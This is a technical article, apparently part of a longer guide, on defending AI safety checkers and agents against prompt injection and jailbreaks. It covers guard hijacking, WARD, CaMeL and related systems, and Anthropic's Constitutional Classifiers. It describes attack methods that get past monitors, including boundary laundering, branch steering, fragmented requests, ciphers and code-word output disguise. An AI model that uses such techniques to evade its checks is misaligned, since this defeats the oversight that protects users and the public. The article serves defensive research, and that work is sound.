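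A guard has to identify from its input where the material under review begins and ends, and that material can cause it to get this wrong. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that attack text could make each of five open guards pass most of the content it had previously flagged. Retraining one guard removed much, but not all, of its weakness.

Developers often respond to injection by adding a line to the policy that tells the guard to ignore any instructions in the content. This can help when the content contains instructions. It doesn't help when the content misleads the guard into judging the wrong text, because content can do that without giving any instructions. Kanwat tried adding such a line, and the weakness was unchanged.

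Instruction hierarchy training leaves the same gap, because it settles conflicts between instructions and here there may be no conflict. The five guards included gpt-oss-safeguard, which has both hierarchy training and a separate message for its policy. A perfect score on the hijacking test would therefore not show that a guard always judges the right text.

### Leaving the written rules out

A developer can avoid any competition between rules and content by keeping the rules out of the checker's input. A traditional classifier receives only the content, so it has no written policy for the content to override or imitate. Activation probes, which read the main model's activations, take no written rules either.

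Such classifiers can also be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard when trained on tens of thousands of good examples, as OpenAI acknowledges. But each policy change requires new examples and retraining, which is slow when a new kind of harm appears. They also remain vulnerable to disguised wording.

OpenAI uses both kinds in its own services. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner, on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, reviews only that content. This saves computing power but adds no protection against injection, because a harmful answer that the classifiers pick out still gets through if it misleads the reasoning model. A stricter service could block any answer that either the classifiers or the reasoning model flags, but it would have many more false positives, because OpenAI tunes the small classifiers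 to catch nearly everything relevant and leaves the fine distinctions to the reasoning model.

### Marking the content and scoring its parts

A guard that needs a written policy can at least have a clear boundary around the content it checks. The developer reserves two tokens that never occur in ordinary text, and the program places one before the content and one after it. The program also tokenizes the content separately, with special tokens switched off, so that a typed imitation of a marker is treated as ordinary text. Databases use a similar separation to prevent text typed into a form from running as a command.

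The database software enforces its separation, while a language model has to learn what the markers mean. When Kanwat added markers to a guard without retraining it, they made almost no difference. After retraining, they helped little against attacks prepared in advance, but more against an attacker who could read the guard's score after every attempt, as anyone with a copy of an open guard can. The retrained guard resisted this attacker on 16 of 50 items with markers and 3 of 50 without.

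The retraining addressed the tendency to judge only part of the text. Its rule is that content should score at least as high as its most harmful part:

target score = max(score of the whole, score of part 1, score of part 2, …)

If the guard scores a dangerous passage 0.97 on its own and a harmless passage 0.01, but scores the two together only 0.05, the target for the combination is 0.97. The formula also includes the score of the whole because some content is harmful only in combination, such as a set of instructions in which each half looks harmless.

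If a guard is trained to ignore whatever an attacker adds, the attacker could put the harmful material in the added text. Kanwat trained one version of the guard this way, and it flagged 0.8% of items in which the harm was in the added text. The version trained on the maximum flagged at least 95% of them.

A service can also apply the formula without retraining by splitting each text and running the guard on every piece. This requires one extra run per piece, and the program has to identify where to split. Kanwat's program used a fixed list of patterns, and attacks that the list did not cover often got through. Splitting also raised the false positive rate on a set of harmless documents, such as forms and chat logs, from 5.8% to 9.8%, while the retrained guard stayed at about 5%.

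The retraining had little downside for that guard, a 3-billion-parameter model called Shieldstral. But the same method raised the false-positive rate of a small version of Llama Guard 3 from 2.4% to 22.5% on harmless text with harmless additions of the same form, and Kanwat could not explain why.

### WARD, a guard trained on attacks against itself

Developers can also train a guard to flag attacks aimed at guards. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. The guard, also called WARD, reads each page as HTML code and as a screenshot, and decides whether someone has planted an instruction for the agent. It screens a model's input rather than its answer, but faces the same problem of text aimed at the checker.

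Guards built to detect harmful content are poor at detecting planted instructions. On the WARD test set, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B caught 40.7% of the pages with planted instructions and Llama Guard 4 caught 23.2%, even though nothing on the pages was aimed at the guard.

The training has three stages. In the first, the guard learns from about 178,000 samples, roughly half of them malicious. The researchers added harmless text to many of the harmless pages, using the same kinds of pop-ups, banners and messages that carried the attacks, so that the guard would not learn to flag every pop-up. In the second stage, they added text aimed at the guard to 10,500 malicious samples, kept the label "malicious", and mixed in 10,500 harmless samples.

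In the third stage, a language model writes an attack, a validator discards it if it is unrealistic or no longer malicious, and the guard judges the rest. The attacking model gets up to five attempts per page and keeps a record of what worked. The researchers then train the guard on the attacks that got through, with a full reward for the right label and location, half for the right label alone, and none for a wrong label. They ran three cycles, each against the updated guard.

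The table shows how text aimed at the guard affects recall, the share of malicious pages that the guard flags. Each figure is an unweighted average of Cao and colleagues' results on five test sets. WebAgentGuard, the strongest earlier guard in their comparison, comes from a team that overlaps with theirs.

| Guard | No text aimed at guard | In HTML | In screenshot | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
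| WebAgentGuard 4B | 70% | 40% | 61% | 41% |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | 76% | 39% | 65% | 54% |
| WARD 0.8B, first stage only | 99% | 62% | 89% | 66% |
| WARD 0.8B, all stages | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Text aimed at a guard can mislead it even if it detects ordinary attacks well. The first-stage version caught nearly every ordinary attack, but it missed about a third of the pages when such text was in the HTML. The second stage raised recall to 100%, even though the exact attack texts in the test had not appeared in training.

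That 100% is limited evidence, because the test texts were all of one general type and every page that contained them was malicious. The harmless samples in the second stage came from the original training set and contained no text aimed at the guard, so WARD may have learned that any such text means an attack. That rule is reasonable for shopping sites, but it could cause false positives on a security blog that discusses prompt injection. Someone could also get a harmless page blocked by planting such text in a comment. For an answer checker, the training set should probably include harmless answers with the same kind of text, so that the guard learns to judge the rest of the answer.

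The adaptive tests are more informative. The attacking program from the third stage was given ten attempts per page on websites it had not used in training, and it got past the two sizes of WARD on 3.1% and 5.6% of pages. Without the third stage, the smaller version failed on 28.8%. This shows that training against a live opponent makes the guard more resistant than fixed examples alone do, although the test used the same attacking program, running on the same language model, as the training.

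Cao and colleagues therefore also tested the guards with another team's attack framework, using a different attacking model and text tasks such as answering questions and summarising reports instead of web pages. The attacker rewrote its text over several rounds using the guard's responses. Across 1,700 samples, it succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, 46% against DataSentinel, and 92% against both PromptArmor and PromptGuard. PromptGuard is a small classifier that takes no written policy, so leaving out the policy does not protect a checker against an attacker who keeps rewriting.

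These figures leave out false positives. WARD's false positive rate was low, about 0.25% of steps in tests with a GPT-4o agent, but it comes from ordinary web browsing and may not hold for reports or program code. The researchers also say that WARD may miss attacks hidden in tiny changes to a page's pixels, which contain no readable instruction.

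## Rules enforced by ordinary code

Training helps a guard model resist instructions planted in the text it judges, but the model has to read that text, and some attacks still work. Ordinary program code does not interpret language. If a line of code blocks every answer with a score of 0.5 or more, no story or claim of authority in the answer will make the code let it through. But someone has to write the rule exactly, and nobody knows how to write an exact rule for what counts as harmful.

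### Five degrees of separation

A developer who wants a model to follow a rule can put the rule in five places. These places differ in how much of the decision an attacker's text can influence.

| Where the rule is | What the attacker's text can influence | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| The main model's own prompt | How the model weighs the rule, and the answer itself | Nothing the model writes |
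| A second model's prompt | The verdict, and how the second model applies its rules | Whatever depends on text the second model never receives |
| A trained classifier that takes no instructions | The score, through the choice of words | The rule, which is fixed in the classifier's parameters, and the form of the output |
| Fixed code acting on a verdict | The verdict that the code receives | The threshold, the comparison and what happens next |
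| Code that tracks where data came from | The content of the data, and which planned branch the program takes | The set of planned actions, and the permissions attached to the data |

Putting a rule in the main model's prompt is the weakest way to enforce it, because the same model applies the rule and writes the answer, and everything else in the conversation can affect both. Instruction hierarchy training makes the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions when others conflict with them, but does not guarantee it. A second model or a classifier can make the decision separately from the model the attacker is steering, but its verdict still depends on the attacker's words.

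Services usually combine these arrangements. Code that acts on a verdict depends on a model or classifier to supply it, while code that tracks data needs only a record of where each value came from and a list of permitted uses, without any verdict about meaning.

### Why a prompt is not a database query

Database engineers once faced a problem that looks similar. In an SQL injection, named after the standard language for querying databases, an attacker types a command into a field meant for something like a surname. If the program pastes that text into its own command, the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the input as data, even if it looks exactly like a command.

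In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues against expecting the same remedy for language models. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, points out that a database handles commands and data separately, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to rank its instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

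He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, using safeguards that contain no language model. For instance, he recommends that a model reading someone's text have only that person's privileges. An assistant that processes email from strangers, for example, should have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

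Current models therefore have no firm boundary between instructions and data, but training like OpenAI's can still lower the rate at which attacks succeed. An answer checker has a further problem that even a perfect boundary would not solve. A parameterised query stops a surname from acting as a command, but it does not stop anyone from entering a false surname. Similarly, a checker's verdict has to depend on the text it reads, so a disguised harmful answer could still get a low score without containing any instructions to the checker.

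### A gate in a dozen lines

A gate can be very short. The one below takes a finished answer and returns either that answer or NOTICE, a fixed message to the user that the service cannot show the answer.

```
function deliver(conversation, answer):
    text = final_text(answer)         # exactly what the user would see
    try:
        reply = checker(conversation, text, time_limit = 2 seconds)
        score = read_number(reply)    # error unless reply is one number
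    on error or timeout:
        record("no verdict")
        return NOTICE
    if 0 <= score and score < THRESHOLD:
        return text
    record("blocked", score)
    return NOTICE
```

Only one line releases the answer, and it runs only if the score is in the expected range and below the threshold. If the code instead blocked scores at or above the threshold and released everything else, it could release an answer when the checker returned an invalid score. For example, most programming languages have a special "not a number" value for failed calculations. Checking whether this value is above or below any threshold gives "false", so the alternative code would release the answer.

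**Errors and timeouts.** The example blocks an answer when the checker fails, which engineers call failing closed. Releasing the answer would be failing open. Suppose the checker fails on one exchange in 1,000 in the earlier service, which has 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Failing closed would withhold about 10,000 harmless answers, twice the number of false positives in the earlier calculation. Failing open would release only 0.1 unchecked harmful exchanges on average, so it looks like the better choice.

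This holds only if failures are random. An attacker who discovers that very long or oddly formed text makes the checker fail can use such text to get past it reliably, even if the checker rarely fails otherwise. Failing closed, which means blocking the answer when the checker fails, is therefore safer where the harm would be severe. The operator can withhold fewer answers by running the checker again before blocking. If failures were independent, one retry would cut the 10,000 withheld answers to about 10. Retrying would not help during an outage of the checker, when a gate that fails closed would block every answer.

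**Numbers and generated text.** Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the gate has to find the verdict in the text. A program that searches the reply for "safe" will also match "unsafe". Guards sometimes give no label, so the example treats any reply other than a single number as a missing verdict.

Calculating the score from the guard's logits for "safe" and "unsafe" is more reliable than interpreting a reply, because it always gives a number. An attacker can still change the score. But the gate never shows the checker's reply to the user or passes it to another model, so anything an attacker smuggled into the reply would have no further effect.

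**The checker should read exactly what the user will see.** If the service translates an answer after checking it, the user sees text the checker never read. A checker with a shorter input limit than the main model may read only the start of a long answer. Chat windows also turn some text into links and images, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that embedded links can carry private information out of a system. In the example, `final_text` has to be the text after all such changes. A streaming service cannot fully do this, because it has to decide on each part of an answer before the rest exists.

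**Routes around the gate.** A gate can only block text that passes through it. A service might store an answer and show it again later without a new check, or an older app might connect directly to the model. Agents add more routes, since a model that can send email or write files can deliver harmful text without displaying an answer. The usual remedy is to allow only one function to send anything out, and to make every app and tool use it. Answers to requests rerouted to a weaker model go through the same function.

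### What code can decide

The wording of an answer cannot change the gate's threshold or its comparison. An attacker can only influence the score, which the checker computes from the attacker's text. The gate is therefore only as reliable as the checker at identifying harmful answers.

The obvious way to write a definition of harm into code is to list forbidden words and phrases, but such a list blocks some harmless answers and misses some harmful ones. A ban on "bomb" would block a history of bomb technology and miss instructions that use a euphemism. David C warns against using such lists to detect prompt injection, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Longer lists do not help, since the same sentence about chemistry can be part of a textbook or a step in a harmful recipe, depending on the question. Even an exact rule, such as one against printing a particular password,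 fails if the model spells the password backwards.

Code does much better with rules about identity, origin or form.

| Rule | What the code compares | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted links | The site's address with a list | Whether a page on a permitted site is harmful |
| Permitted recipients | The email address with a list | What the message contains |
| Permitted formats | The output with a pattern, such as a single number | Whether the number is correct |
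| Tool permissions | The requested tool with a list | Whether a permitted use is wise |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that use such rules to restrict agents. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees what they return. A customer service bot might have just three actions, such as linking to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. With this design, code can in effect guarantee that no reply is harmful, because a person has vetted every possible reply in advance.

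Other designs let the agent do more but guarantee less. To collect a month's invoices, an agent could have a separate model read each file and accept only "yes" or "no" as the answer to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could then be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it could not make the agent send other files. An agent could also commit to a list of steps, such as "read today's calendar" and then "email it to my boss", before reading anything. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a recipient, though it can change the whole message.

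The authors doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees as long as both agents and defences depend on current language models. They think filters that use AI make attacks harder but remain heuristic. Their alternative works by giving up generality, which a chat service has little room to do because it sells free text on any subject.

### CaMeL, a plan made before the data arrives

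CaMeL is the best-known attempt to keep an agent fairly general while code enforces its limits. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a proposal by the blogger and programmer Simon Willison, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), to split an assistant into two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

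The original paper uses the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's address and the name of the document are both in the notes of a recent meeting. CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a program, which might look like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
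send_email(to = address, attachment = fetch(name))
```

The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before anything has opened the notes. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to delete every file, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but that model has no tool for deleting files, and the program has no step that deletes them.

The planted text can also make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Under the original two-model design, the program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker.

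CaMeL deals with this by running the program in its own interpreter, which attaches labels called capabilities to every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). In the example, `address` comes from the notes, so it carries the label of an untrusted source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might allow trusted recipients and ask the user to approve any others.

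CaMeL provides two separate guarantees. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a requirement that the agent's tool calls follow a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. The second guarantee is that every tool call complies with the written policies, so it blocks only what those policies prohibit. With no policies, CaMeL would send Bob's document to the attacker.

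### What the guarantees cost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks to which they can add planted instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts the original system's completion rate at 67%. Later runs by other teams gave lower rates. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL for its own comparison and reported 29 completed tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in that test.

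Peters-Gill and colleagues report that agents without CaMeL average 71% on the same tasks, ranging from 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 89% for GPT-5.5. Subtracting one team's figure from another's would be misleading because the models and adaptations differ. For a fairer comparison, the same researchers ran five models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent could not change its plan after seeing what a tool had returned.

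Policies reduce task success further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning them on halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the Haiku test, CaMeL and CaMeLoT, a system built on it, blocked the same 17 tasks although there was no attack, so rules in code have false positives too. Code can establish with certainty that an address came from an untrusted file, but the user may have wanted the assistant to use it anyway. The operator can ask the user to approve such cases, but Willison worries that people who see too many requests will start approving everything.

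CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another competing system.

### Where the code itself can fail

An attacker cannot use text to make the interpreter ignore a policy, but may be able to exploit a mistake in how it tracks data. Garby and colleagues identified two leaks. A program might set a flag to "on" and switch it off only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the interpreter never labels the flag as depending on the balance. If the program then sends an email whenever the flag is on, the email reveals that the balance is high. Planted text cannot add these lines because only the privileged model writes the program, but that model could write similar ones by accident.

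The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may give away one bit of information. One bit is usually tolerable, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

The LLMbda researchers responded with a small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a label at every step. They used a computer to check the proofs of the language's security properties. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, even though the agent's checks were always on. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

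CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applications from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague, and they planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, and its privileged model wrote a plan that also emailed the applications to an outsider.

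The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, some request will make one agent pass the tool's output to another as part of an instruction. The proof assumes only that the agents can carry out ordinary combinations of tool calls. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents a trusted part for instructions and a separate part for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This resembles a parameterised database query, and it works because code, rather than a language model, keeps the two parts separate.

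They tested it on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and no policies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

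All of the roughly nine attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. Neither version of CaMeL made a measurable difference for GPT-5.5, because the model resisted every attack without help. The case for using CaMeL with strong models therefore depends on attacks outside the benchmark. The benchmark's attacks were not adapted to each model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it included.

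CaMeLoT, another successor from 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL applies each policy as the program reaches a tool call, so it may do most of a long task before a policy stops it. If CaMeLoT finds a violation, it describes the problem to the privileged model so that the model can write a better plan. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts available only while the program is running, such as who currently has access to a file.

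Checking whole plans also allows rules about order and completion, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer" or "close every ticket you open". In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to enforce, so the result demonstrates a new ability but is not a fair comparison of the two systems.

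### Why CaMeL does not judge answers

CaMeL protects a user from other people's text. It trusts the user's own request and, as Tallam and Miller point out, does not inspect the agent's final output. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. If a user asks for instructions for a weapon, the privileged model may refuse, but if it agrees, it can write a one-step program that prints them without violating any rule about recipients or sources. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) classes CaMeL as a change to how an agent is built, not to how it is monitored.

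When an agent operates a computer by clicking on the screen, code cannot interpret the actions it is supposed to control. A policy can restrict `send_email` because the name and the recipient have a fixed meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write long plans with a branch for each situation it could predict. The average plan had about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo.

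The design kept planted instructions from adding actions, but it also made the agent complete far fewer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts at each. It also remained vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering. In this attack, a deceptive element on the page leads the quarantined model to report something false, which sends the program down the wrong branch. The researchers tried to catch this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by adding a second model as a check. Their attacks got past both checks, and broader checks interfered with too many harmless tasks. Where code could not determine what an action meant, the defence again depended on learned judgments and a choice of threshold.

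An answer checker cannot avoid this by copying CaMeL's division of labour. The monitoring benchmark describes, but does not include in its comparison, a monitor in which one part reads the untrusted content and another decides the verdict. This split can keep injected instructions away from the part that decides. But the verdict still depends on the content, so if the part that reads it misses the harm, it will pass on a false report.

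The short gate already has most of the protection CaMeL could give it. Its checker, like CaMeL's quarantined model, has no tools and can return only one value, and nothing in the answer can change how the code uses that value. The gate will still release a harmful answer if a disguise lowers its score below the threshold. To prevent that, developers have to train a checker whose score is harder to lower with disguises.

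## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Constitutional Classifiers are answer checkers that Anthropic built only to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on many disguised versions of harmful requests and answers, and pays outsiders to try to break them. It described the first system in January 2025 and a second, which needs much less computation, in January 2026.

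Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. But a technique that works on one question often works on similar ones, so the steps are probably not independent. A universal jailbreak would remove most of the protection that comes from needing many answers.

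### Training data from a written constitution

The constitution is a plain-language list of content the classifiers should allow and content they should block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples for its classifiers, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy each time it classifies content.

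In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a language model without refusal training first writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model reads descriptions of attack techniques and invents new attacks. The researchers also add a large pool of harmless texts to reduce false positives. To cover a new kind of harm, they can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

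The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the user's prompt, and the output classifier read only Claude's answer. An answer in a secret code would look harmless to the output classifier, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up such a code.

After each token Claude wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. For training, the researchers labeled every position in a harmful answer "harmful", including the opening words. They first trained the classifier on its separate score at each position, then gradually switched to the highest score so far. This matches how the service used the classifier, since a single score above the threshold ended the answer.

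In Anthropic's tests, classifiers resisted more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more examples or more kinds of disguise. Oblakov and colleagues could not tell whether data or size limited the performance of their small guard.

### The prototype and the 10,000-prompt test

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a bounty programme. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to all ten weapons-related questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of the techniques in the 113 reports had got answers to all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

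One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a bug in the surrounding code let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that gained points through their length.

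In the researchers' later analysis of these attempts, even a model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer only about 16% of the time, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions. Refusal training lowered this rate to 14%. Adding the input classifier, which checks the prompt, accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate to 2%. Adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

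The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's announcement, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%.

The test that showed the fall from 86% to 4.4% favored the classifiers in some ways. All the prompts were disguised versions of the same ten questions. The researchers had removed prompts that failed against a model without refusal training, which raised the success rate for Claude without the classifiers. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. However, they set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data,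 and the system refused over 95% of such attempts. Nobody adapted these attacks after seeing what the classifiers blocked.

The added refusals, on 0.38% of ordinary conversations, amount to 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which covers all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. A service that needed the wider protection would therefore have refused more harmless requests.

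### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to jailbreak a version of the system on eight questions about chemical weapons. During the challenge, it offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The system withstood attacks for five days, but four participants or teams passed all eight levels in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal. It judged another borderline because it required feeding in parts of an answer and adapting the technique to several questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question with techniques that were not universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

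Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 chats, but only for the 339 people who answered at least one question. In all, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours. Neither total measures how long a skilled attacker needs, since people who failed spent most of the hours.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to judge the answer or try to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers. But a real attacker could work for longer than a week and would have no reason to report a success.

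The most successful participants used ciphers, role-play, innocent substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection. Ciphers and substitutes made the answer hard for the output classifier to interpret. Moving the rules into training data does not make a language model immune to prompt injection, because the input classifier still reads a template describing its task, followed by the attacker's text.

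### Two ways past separate classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that further testing of the first design had uncovered two broad weaknesses. One is the reconstruction attack, in which the user scatters the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and asks Claude to put them together. The input classifier may not detect the request because it never appears in one piece.

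In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets Claude to disguise its answer. Some disguises, such as standard encodings, are recognisable without the question. However well it is trained, an output classifier cannot reliably detect disguises that depend on the question, such as code words defined in it, because the same text could be a harmless answer to another question. Attackers can also combine the two methods so that neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful alone.

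Government testers had already found similar problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers, before and after release. Their attacks included ciphers and harmful text split into harmless-looking parts. They also found that false statements planted in the text could make early classifiers pass harmful content, a weakness Anthropic patched.

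The testers developed a universal jailbreak that encoded whole harmful conversations in a form the classifiers missed. Anthropic says this led it to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness instead of patching that one attack. The post doesn't describe the new structure, but it was probably the move to exchange classifiers, which address this kind of disguise directly. Cunningham and colleagues also thank both institutes for testing versions of their system.

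The institutes had much better access than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against the safeguards. Their successes are therefore weaker evidence of what an outsider can do, but this kind of access is an efficient way to find design faults. This account comes from Anthropic, which gives no figures for the effort involved or for how much each change helped.

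### What a disguise costs the attacker

Complicated disguises can make Claude's answers worse by adding extra work. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised answers. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of Claude's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

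This loss is called the jailbreak tax. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears once the jailbreak has worked:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

By this formula, the tax in Anthropic's two examples was 56% and 34%. Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and checked the answers, which avoided having to judge the quality of weapon recipes. Some attacks that reworded the request removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics, while one that filled the prompt with examples of compliance barely reduced it.

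Stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science benchmarks. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Much of the difference arose because 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the stronger models could read ciphers that Haiku could not. Losses were larger on questions that required reasoning than on questions of fact.

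Most of these 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the 7.7% does not measure how much performance a model loses in a successful attack. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out by itself, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. This seems right, since an attacker can choose the working technique that reduces performance least, which makes the average over all techniques irrelevant.

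### The exchange classifier

The second system began by replacing the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier. This classifier first judges the user's prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes, each in the context of everything before it. This exposes code words and makes the fragments of a request easier to recognise once Claude starts to assemble them.

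Cunningham and colleagues' existing input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when they gave it the answer too, so they did not need to train a special model for this. Software can store the classifier's calculations for the earlier text, which avoids reprocessing the whole conversation for each batch. The new design still took about 50% more computation to run than the old one, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

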